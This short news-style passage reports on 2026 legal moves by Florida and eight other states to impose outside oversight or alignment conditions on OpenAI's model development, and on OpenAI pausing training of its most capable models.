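In September, Florida requested a court order that would stop OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and its attorney general argued that the company cannot properly regulate its own technology (Walker and Lotz, 2026, *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*). The eight states that sued OpenAI in October want to bar it from building self-improving models unless it can ensure that they are aligned with human values. Florida's request is easier to enforce because a judge can check whether an outside monitor is in place, but there is no agreed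 test for alignment.

Florida's motion was still pending in mid-November. After the filing, OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards. The lawsuit may not have caused the pause, because OpenAI had already paused some of its largest training runs by August, after the Hugging Face attack.
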